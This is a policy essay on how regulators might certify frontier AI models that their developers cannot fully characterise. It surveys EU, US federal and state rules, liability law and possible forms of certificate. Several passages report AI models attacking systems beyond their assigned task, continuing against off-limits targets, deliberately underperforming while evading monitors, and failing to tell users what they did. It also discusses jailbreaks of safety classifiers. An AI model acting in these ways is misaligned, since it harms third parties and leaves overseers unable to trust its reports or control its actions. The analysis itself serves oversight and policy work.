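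Nobody yet knows how well the approach works. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation" of the technology. GlobalAutoRegs summarises papers from a follow-up meeting in October 2026, where the United Kingdom listed requirements in the new regulation that have no corresponding method of assessment. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. It warned that investigators may be unable to see why such a system made a decision, reproduce the decision or find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the main issues before considering amendments.

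Driverless cars have a narrow task, and officials can compare their performance with that of a careful driver. It is not obvious which person a general-purpose model should be compared with. A model that matched competent humans in every field would also be able to hack computer systems competently.

Monitoring is the most promising part to borrow. A company that hosts its model can keep a complete record of what the model writes and does, which is more than a car's data recorder provides. The company would also need to know which events are warning signs. For cars, the European Commission tested measures of near misses on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, where guessing would give 0.5. AI developers have no comparable collection of near misses, and would first have to agree on what counts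 as a near miss.

Responsibility is another unsolved problem. British officials have considered approving a driving system separately from the car, which would let a supplier sell it to several manufacturers without repeating every assessment. They warned that the requirements would be hard to divide, that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and that legal responsibility could be unclear. In many AI products, one company similarly supplies the model and another adds the tools and sells the result.

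## What do current rules require of a developer that cannot fully describe its model?

Rules for other products require makers to know how their product works, to make an effort to know, or to disclose what is not known. The FDA requires the maker of a high-risk device to explain how the device works. In the United States, a car manufacturer must use reasonable care before it certifies a vehicle. Drug companies must state on the label when nobody has established how a drug works. No AI developer could completely describe its model, and the rules now in force for frontier AI mostly require effort and disclosure.

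### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk that a highly capable model will cause serious harm across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models from intrusion and theft.

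These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not define a good evaluation. In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice to fill that gap. The Code is voluntary, but CSET expects regulators to assume that companies following it comply with the Act, while other companies have to prove compliance another way. When the Code came out, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI voiced support, and Meta said it would not sign.

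The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code that deals with dangerous abilities. Independent experts drafted it on the assumption that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. A developer that signs must write a report on each model that gives a "high-level description" of the model's design, capabilities and propensities, and states how the developer intends the model to behave. The developer must also explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model. The Code therefore requires much less knowledge than the FDA requires of device makers.

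### How the Code handles ignorance

Measure 3.2 of the Code requires a developer to run state-of-the-art evaluations for each risk it has identified, including open-ended testing to look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This goes further than the company safety plans that Barnett and Thiergart summarised in 2024, which provided only for tests of threats already listed.

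The measure sets no minimum amount of open-ended testing, so a developer could argue that a few days were enough. Another weakness is that the testing's stated purpose is to understand the particular risk being assessed. Every developer must examine four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and look for others. A specialist exploring how a model might help hackers could easily miss an ability that fits none of these risks.

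The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for evaluations of most risks. METR had 10 for its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. The Code also requires outside evaluators, unless the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model counts as no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process.

Appendix 3.2 requires developers to keep the risk of under-elicitation as low as current techniques allow, for example by adjusting test-time compute, scaffolds and tools, and by fine-tuning the model. They must get at least as much out of the model as likely misusers could. They must also test the model the way customers will use it, so a developer that plans to sell a model with a web browser and a command line must include both in its tests.

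The developer writes the risk scenarios itself, so it decides who the likely misusers are. This choice greatly affects the amount of testing. At about $10 per run, the average in UK AISI's hacking tests, an amateur with $100 can afford 10 attempts and a gang with $1 million can afford 100,000. If the attempts were independent and all failed, 10 attempts would put the upper limit on the success rate at 26 percent, while 100,000 would put it at 0.003 percent. The Code specifies that developers should plan for weight thieves roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the theft, but it gives no such figures for people who misuse the product.

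Measure 4.1 requires the developer to allow for what its tests may have missed. The developer defines risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests did not elicit the model's full capabilities, those capabilities improve after testing, or people get around the safeguards. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size.

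A developer can only choose a sensible margin if it knows roughly how wrong its tests tend to be. This is probably the hardest thing the Code requires a developer to know. The measure mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which suggests that a developer could compare what it measured before each past release with the best performance anyone later got from the same model. But such a record takes years to build, and a developer would have none for a kind of ability that first appeared in its newest model.

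Each developer must also estimate, in the framework that describes its general approach, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range or a probability distribution, and it must include its assumptions and uncertainties. This requirement is realistic, since single-number forecasts of particular skills have been so inaccurate. The estimate would at least record whether a developer had expected a jump like the one in exploit-writing between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

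### Saying when the safety argument would fail

Measure 7.2 comes closest to requiring developers to disclose what they do not know. The model report must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable, give details of the safety margin, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A developer might write, for example, that its conclusion depends on nobody running the model for more than 50 million tokens per task, or on the weights staying secret. Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, and this measure does part of that.

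The developer sends the full report only to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. CSET criticises the Code for giving the public little transparency. Developers have to publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they are exempt if the model is as safe as an earlier one. Outside researchers may therefore never learn which assumption they should try to disprove.

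Measure 7.6 also requires a developer to update the report when there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the justification. Its examples include further training, new tools, more computing time per task, an incident involving a similar model, and better methods of evaluation. The measure would plausibly also cover a better scaffold built outside the company, if the developer heard about it. If the developer itself makes a change that undermines the justification, it must finish a new assessment before it releases the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, a model's abilities have not changed or a better model will replace it within a month.

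Many of the deadlines depend on what the developer has noticed. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, such a deadline would have begun to run only a week after the break-in ended, when OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. The drafters seem to have anticipated this problem, since they warn that information about an incident is often scattered or lost by the time a company learns of it, and they require developers to keep track of relevant information beforehand.

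The exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one also depends heavily on what the developer has noticed. A model qualifies if its scores on quick benchmarks are no higher than the earlier model's, if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, and if there are no known differences that would raise the risk. The developer must allow for measurement error, but two models with equal scores on a quick benchmark may still perform very differently with a larger token budget.

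### A report instead of an approval

A developer that follows the Code must not release a model until the developer itself has decided that the risks are acceptable, but it does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval. It has to give the AI Office the model report by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office believes that the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer promptly sends an interim version containing the safety justification.

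Europe therefore regulates its most capable AI models much as the United States regulates cars, with the authority checking them after release. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it.

How well this works depends on the people who read the reports. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting asked for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also complained that nobody there was responsible for following frontier AI developments. An official who has not kept up with new scaffolds cannot easily tell whether a developer's elicitation was state of the art.

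### The United States in 2026

Until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the White House had mainly tried to stop the states from regulating AI safety. American policy then changed quickly. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a lawyer's case for federal legislation, reports that senior Trump administration officials are on record as having considered mandatory FDA-style licensing before release.

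The order that President Trump signed on June 2 was much milder. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic intelligence, would lead the tests of hacking ability. The order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing, and it did not require developers to know or disclose anything in particular.

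Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock explains that, in practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The decision followed the discovery of a vulnerability whose severity was disputed. Bullock objects that the government seemed to have been caught by surprise, used legal powers not designed for AI, and gave the company no due process, but he does not say that the decision was wrong.

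OpenAI then released its next model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners on June 26. It said that the government had requested this limited preview, and it told the government who the partners were. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. The centre is an advocacy group that distrusts the administration, but Bullock, who is more sympathetic to government action, also describes the export decision as the start of a de facto licensing regime.

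In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a developer had to show to get a model cleared. Officials may have wanted a measured limit on the model's hacking ability, proof of a serious attempt to find that limit, or time to prepare for the release. This secrecy is a particular problem for a developer that does not know its own model well, because it cannot tell which gaps in its knowledge to mention if it does not know what officials are looking for.

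In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. The accord creates no legal duty. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely focused on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety.

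*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force ("super intelligence") has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but it is harder to check whether those tests found everything important. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they do what they do.

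### The FRONTIER Act and other bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to write federal oversight into law, first with a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Companies would have had to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each model, and private auditors would have assessed whether the companies' precautions were adequate. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have received $100 million a year and the power to license the auditors. In exchange, the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

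Bullock thought the draft was the best federal proposal so far but did not want Congress to pass it as written. He found it unclear whether a company would have to do anything when an auditor judged its precautions inadequate. The draft also protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law. An engineer who noticed an alarming new ability in a model would usually have no violation to report. Because most gaps in a company's knowledge are legal, this protection would have missed many of the people best placed to reveal them.

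In July, Obernolte introduced a more detailed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, but the July 22 text is still a useful example of how a law might address what developers don't know about their own models. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before or at release, a developer would have to publish a report describing the model's intended use, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the results of those assessments. As in Europe, the developer would not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

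The bill defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. A developer could argue that an ability nobody had imagined was not foreseeable. A court might answer that a company can foresee hacking, or escape from its control, without knowing exactly how a model would do either. The court's argument looks stronger after the Hugging Face breach.

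The rule against false statements is also lenient towards developers that don't know what their models can do. A developer may not "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement in its report, and even then the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose a developer tests its model with a tiny token budget and reports that it cannot write working exploits. If the developer believed this, it would not have broken the rule, however careless the test was. The reasonable-care rule for American carmakers is stricter.

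The bill would also require each of the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess the developer's precautions at least every six months. This would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The assessor would have to describe any limits on its ability to do the job properly.

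The bill also covers abilities discovered later. If the assessor concludes from new information or "emergent model capabilities" that its earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to tell the government and the developer. The developer then has up to 21 days to send the government its response and the assessor's opinion of that response. This process could take four weeks, and the model would normally stay in use during that time. If the assessor sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

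The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, supported by facts. The government would therefore need evidence of danger to stop a model, so a model that neither it nor the company knows much about would stay available. Under pre-market approval, the company would have to produce evidence that the model was safe before selling it.

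The bill's standard for acceptable precautions requires more knowledge than its other provisions. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. An assessor would therefore have to estimate the probability of a disaster involving abilities that nobody has found. It would also have unusual incentives. Victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. But the government could revoke its licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the failure and recommended an adequate remedy, so an assessor that wanted to keep its licence would have good reason to report every doubt.

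Some later proposals would let the government examine models itself or give it more power to hold back their release. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that included a duty of care for AI companies. Such a duty generally requires reasonable precautions, so companies would be judged on their effort. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

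In November, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in the House, and by early December two more proposals had appeared, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. MeriTalk describes the American AI Security Act, and Hashim and colleagues compare the other two with the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | When the government could stop it | Main demand on the developer |
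|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed private organisations | After finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Effort and disclosure |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Before release, if the developer has not followed the NSA's recommendations | Disclosure to the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release, by refusing approval | Enough knowledge to win approval |
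| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Before the company uses or releases the model, if it seems unacceptably dangerous | Knowledge that the model meets federal standards |

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to check a model for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This may be a sensible way to stop officials from delaying a product indefinitely, but the models that are hardest to evaluate would be the most likely to be released without a finished evaluation.

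The SAFE AI Act would allow CAISI to limit how quickly a company's models gain abilities, or how much computing and other resources go into them. This could give evaluators time to catch up, although CAISI would still need tests that can measure those gains. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the bills they compare, but object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the government would have emergency powers almost at once.

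As of December 4, 2026, Congress had not passed any of these bills. The Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House leaders of both parties support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, but those limits would not require anyone to test a model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models. The law firm adds that divided government makes the rules' scope and timing uncertain, and Trump has resisted measures that he thinks would hold the industry back.

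### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly identical disclosure duties, according to Bullock. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, publish information about each new model and the results of their safety tests, and report serious incidents. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Only Illinois also requires an outside audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the law refers to generally accepted auditing standards without giving the state clear power to write its own. Bullock fears that auditors will compete to be the least troublesome. New York's regulator has some power to add detail, but California has no realistic way to make a developer expand a thin report. Bullock cites xAI, which complied with California's law by publishing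 a bare-bones framework. All three laws require a developer to disclose what it does about risk, so a developer that has done little to look for risks will have little to report.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A developer may also have to pay for harm that it did not foresee. EU law makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if they were not negligent. Since 1985, however, manufacturers have had a defence if they can prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect when the product went on the market.

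The EU's new product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, keeps this defence. It applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and it makes clear that software is a product. The relevant knowledge also includes what people learn while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A company that hosts its AI model and keeps updating it may therefore remain in control for as long as anyone uses it. Member states may exclude the defence in some cases.

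The test is objective. A court asks what the most advanced accessible knowledge would have revealed, regardless of what the company itself knew. A developer therefore could not gain the defence by refusing to test its model, because the rule requires it to try to find out whatever anyone in the field could.

For an unknown ability, the defence would depend largely on how people discovered the ability. If a criminal had used o3 to find the Linux flaw that Sean Heelan discovered, and had injured somebody by exploiting it, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that nobody could have discovered the ability, because Heelan used only existing methods. The defence would be more plausible if the harm depended on a technique invented two years later, especially if the developer had published the weights and could no longer change or withdraw them.

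A court might also reject the defence on the ground that everybody knows models have undiscovered abilities. An English court reasoned similarly in 2001, when it applied the 1985 directive to suppliers whose blood had infected patients with hepatitis C. The suppliers argued that they could not have identified the infected bags, but the court held them liable because the risk that some blood carried the infection was already known. AI developers likewise know that their tests miss things. But a court could reasonably require knowledge of a more specific danger, since "this model may be able to do something we have not thought of" is much vaguer than "some of this blood carries hepatitis".

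A victim would face other obstacles before the defence became relevant. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so an ability is not automatically a defect. A security company, for example, may want a model that writes exploits. The victim might do better to argue that the product lacked a safeguard. The directive also compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

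The SAFE AI Act would go further in one respect. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, whether individuals or companies. Unless Congress added a similar defence, a developer might be liable for behaviour that no test available at the time could have revealed.

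## What could an approval certify about such a model?

Courts judge a product after it has hurt somebody, but an authority that approves a model before release has to commit to a particular claim about it. The claims that would most reassure the public are generally the hardest to support.

| Claim, from strongest to weakest | Evidence that would support it | How it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
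| The model lacks a dangerous ability | It fails by a wide margin, even when testers can do more with it than any attacker could | Somebody invents a better method, or the model hid the ability |
| The model did not show the ability under a stated effort | Records of every run, with the tools, token budget and staff time | Real attacks differ from the tasks, or the developer left out some runs |
| Safeguards hold even if the model has the ability | Skilled people attack the finished product and fail | Somebody finds a new way round the safeguards, or steals the weights |
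| The model is acceptable for a limited use or set of users | Tests in that use, checks on the users, and monitoring | A user misbehaves, or the model goes beyond its task |
| The developer followed a sound process | Inspectors read the records and interview staff | Everybody followed the procedure, and the procedure missed the danger |

The order is approximate. For example, safeguards that had to withstand a hostile government would be harder to certify than a set of failed tests.

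### Claiming that an ability is missing

An authority could honestly make the strongest claim about some models. A tiny model that fails the easiest security exercises, even after fine-tuning and thousands of attempts, is very unlikely to be able to break into a bank. Developers make similar judgements about larger models when the test results are far from the danger level. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the company's weapons threshold to need only the company's ordinary protections. A model reaches that threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

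But Anthropic also found that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. The claim is therefore easiest to support for models far from the threshold, where the public needs it least. To support it near the threshold, an authority would need testers who could get more out of the model than any future attacker, or a weight-inspection method that had passed a blind trial. Nobody can currently offer either for a frontier model.

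An approval also depends on the model having done its best in the tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. These tests show that evaluators can't rule out deliberate underperformance just by monitoring the model's written reasoning, though they don't show that Astra underperforms of its own accord. Fine-tuning the model on similar tasks is probably a better check, though not a conclusive one.

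### A hypothetical certificate

A claim about what a model did under a stated testing effort is much easier to defend. As an invented example, suppose an authority wants to certify how "Model M" performed at breaking into company networks.

| Item | Hypothetical certificate for Model M |
|---|---|
| Product | One exact version of the weights, with a digital fingerprint |
| Result | No success on 60 tasks, with one attempt at each |
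| Tasks | A random selection, by the authority, from 600 exercises in breaking into a practice network |
| Tools | Command line, web browser, debugger, and a scaffold that condenses long runs |
| Token budget | 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Staff effort | 400 hours by specialists, who trained the model not to refuse and tuned the set-up on separate tasks |
| Upper limit | A success rate of about 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence, for this set-up |
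| Margin | The authority treats 20 percent as unacceptable, four times the upper limit |
| Expiry | Six months after issue |
| Events that void it | Further training; more tools or tokens for customers; loss of control over the weights; a success by anyone on a comparable task; signs that the model held back |

The upper limit comes from the rule of three (3 ÷ 60 = 5 percent). The testers use a different task each time because repeated attempts at a few tasks would provide less independent evidence. The authority picks the tasks so that the developer can't choose ones it knows the model will fail. The 60 runs would cost about $600 at UK AISI's average of about $10 a run for hacking tasks, so nearly all the expense would be the specialists' time.

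A determined attacker might use up a fourfold margin. In UK AISI's example of a model attempting hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about 5 percentage points to the success rate. If Model M started at the 5 percent limit and improved at that pace, three doublings would bring it to 20 percent. Each attempt would then use 400 million tokens and cost perhaps $80. The margin may be adequate for a product that caps each customer's tokens, but it would be much too small for weights that anyone could download.

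A buyer may infer that Model M, with this set-up, probably succeeds at no more than about one in twenty exercises of this kind, but not that it is unable to break into networks. With a true success rate of 1 percent, it would still fail all 60 tasks 55 percent of the time, and an attacker who could make 300 independent attempts would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

The 5 percent in the certificate is an upper limit on how often the model succeeds at a certain kind of exercise, not the probability that the model is dangerous. Somebody still has to judge how closely that exercise resembles a real attack. The certificate doesn't cover writing fraudulent emails or designing a virus. It also doesn't cover whether the model might attack something without being asked while sorting invoices, which is a question about propensity and needs a different test.

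The authority would also have to know about every test the developer had commissioned. Suppose the model's true success rate is 5 percent. A single set of 60 tasks then has about a 5 percent chance of producing no successes. If the developer commissions ten such sets, the chance that at least one produces no successes rises to 38 percent, and the developer could submit only that one. A public register that listed each test before it began would make this selective reporting harder.

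Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests did not establish reliability across settings.

### When a developer cannot rule an ability out

A developer can protect against a dangerous ability before knowing whether a model has it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic explained that its policy at the time required these safeguards unless the company had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold for them.

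Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on some weapons-related proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic released it while continuing to evaluate it, and said it might remove the safeguards if they proved unnecessary. It ruled out needing the next, stricter level of protection. Anthropic was therefore claiming that the model was still far from one threshold while admitting doubt about a nearer one.

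The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to counter universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a product's safeguards. It did not intend them to stop someone from looking up a single, widely available fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

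Anthropic also protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. For example, if the limit were 10 megabytes per second and the weights took up a terabyte, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which would give the company time to notice. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers.

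OpenAI faced a similar decision on August 6, 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published the next day, reports that after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent, including during training and tests.

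Less than four weeks later, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had built a chain of exploits that could take over a computer when its browser opened a prepared web page. In a test with 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before acting, its staff would have spent those weeks working with a Critical model under weaker controls.

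OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the small group of testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

### What it costs to assume the worst

A developer that assumes a model has an ability can act without first finding the exact limit. Wrongly assuming an ability is also easier to correct than wrongly ruling it out. Anthropic could remove an unnecessary classifier from Opus 4 in an afternoon, but nobody could take back instructions that had already helped someone make a weapon.

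Much of the burden falls on legitimate users. OpenAI warned that its safeguards for Astra might slow or stop honest work, including long tasks and some tasks with no obvious connection to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a task that the monitor has paused and let it continue, but when a business uses the model through its own software, the task stops. A hospital's security team that isn't on the list of approved testers may also have to defend its network with a weaker tool.

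The precaution also works only for abilities that somebody has thought of. Anthropic could build a classifier for biological weapons only because it knew roughly what dangerous questions about them look like.

Once a developer assumes that the model has the ability, an approval would need to certify that the safeguards work. On OpenAI's set of prompts designed to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement for a single attempt. But if an attacker had ten prompts of this quality, and each succeeded or failed independently of the others, the chance of at least one getting past Astra would be 59 percent (1 − 0.915^10). For GPT-5.6 Sol, it would be over 99 percent.

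The finished product should be considerably harder to defeat, because OpenAI adds classifiers and checks on users' accounts to the model's own refusals. In its system card, OpenAI sensibly scores some attacks by allowing n attempts and passing the model only if it resists all of them. A certificate for safeguards should likewise state how many attempts they withstood, how skilled the attackers were and how long they had.

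The approval should also specify what kind of breach would void it. Anthropic's testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks of its classifiers, and the company identified ways to fix them. If every such discovery voided an approval, no approval would last long. But the authority needs to agree beforehand on how severe a breach must be to void one. When the American government acted against Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak, it had not said in advance how severe a jailbreak would have to be to justify action. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which would help.

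### Approving a model for particular uses

Certifying a model for a limited use avoids some of these difficulties. An authority could approve a model for summarising medical records in hospitals and require tests on a representative sample of records, much as drug companies run trials on typical patients for the FDA to review. It could also approve particular users. Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain classifiers after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules before. It still monitors them and can switch the classifiers back on.

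Criminals may steal a trusted user's password, though, and an honest user's agent may go beyond its task. Tests of Astra show how hard it is to certify that an agent will stay within its task. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach, to build traps that would reveal whether a model attacks surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

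UK AISI got the opposite ranking in a different simulation. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (attacking a target through software it relies on) in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra carried on after being told that targets not on a list were off limits. The usual safeguards were off here too, and UK AISI cautioned that the model's awareness of being in a simulation might have affected the results.

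Both results may be correct, since a model can stay within one kind of limit and break another. But an official who had seen only OpenAI's traps would probably have certified that Astra stays within its limits better than its predecessor, while one who had seen only UK AISI's simulation would have certified the reverse. An approval for a particular use should therefore rest on tests that resemble that use.

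### A bad result that OpenAI could use

Tests can support a refusal more firmly than an approval, because a few clear cases of bad behaviour are enough to prove that it happens. For example, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the release in late September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

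OpenAI could compare the new model with an earlier version without knowing everything the new model could do or why it behaved this way. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the new model did worse on two safety evaluations. The comparison avoided much of the difficulty of setting an absolute limit, but an earlier version is a useful baseline only if its own behaviour was acceptable.

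The new model was also better in one respect. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it showed less "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. The article also describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. OpenAI had seen the risks of persistence in July, when agents it had trained to be persistent broke into Hugging Face. A buyer who looked only at how many tasks the new model finished might have preferred it to the old one.

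The reports do not name the two evaluations or give scores, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to its next release. OpenAI was also free to ignore the result. An approval rule could have required it to state its standard before the tests and to stop if the model failed.

### Certifying the process

The weakest claim an approval could certify concerns the developer's process. It reveals the least about the model, but an authority can check it most thoroughly. Inspectors can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised, kept the unfavourable results, and passed reports of odd behaviour to the person who approved the release. Proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm would also mostly concern process. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports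 that American senators were considering in September 2026 whether to let the commerce secretary demand such proof.

A developer can do everything its procedures require and still release a dangerous model. Aviation authorities accept evidence about how engineers wrote flight software, but that system did not catch Boeing's mistaken assumptions about pilots. An audit can also be too narrow. Khan (2026) found in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the annual audits in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules would check whether a company had followed its own safety framework, but not whether its public report was complete.

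The stronger claims still require evidence about the developer's process. A record of sixty failures is weak evidence if the developer discarded the successes, as is a safeguard test if engineers changed the product the following week. An authority could reasonably combine claims about the process, the results of a stated testing effort, and the safeguards, each with its own expiry date.

### Should approval be compulsory?

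In *Check Before Launch* (2026), Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centre-left American think tank, argues for compulsory vetting. He points out that the White House already decides which models the public can use, but through improvised orders. The action against Fable 5 did not follow a systematic finding that it was riskier than other models. Companies can also withdraw from voluntary testing whenever they like. Sexton wants independent evaluation before release, with decisions that are public where possible, time-limited and reversible. Either CAISI or licensed private organisations could do the vetting. He acknowledges that CAISI might be slow or come under political pressure, and that private verifiers, whom the developers would pay, might approve models without real scrutiny.

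This case is strongest where it compares formal approval with what the government does now. Sexton's comparison with cars is weaker, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. He also wants the evaluation to answer "Is this model safe to release?", though he concedes that a finding of safety is an assessment and not a scientific fact. Officials could answer narrower questions with more confidence, such as whether a product's safeguards survived 1,000 hours of attack by specialists.

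Khan objects that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI's contribution to its own development, and that even tests for hacking and weapons lack common standards. If Congress made evaluation compulsory before these methods existed, evaluators could end up approving models as a formality or delaying them for reasons they couldn't explain. Approval as a formality seems the more likely outcome under OpenAI's proposal, which would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release. CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

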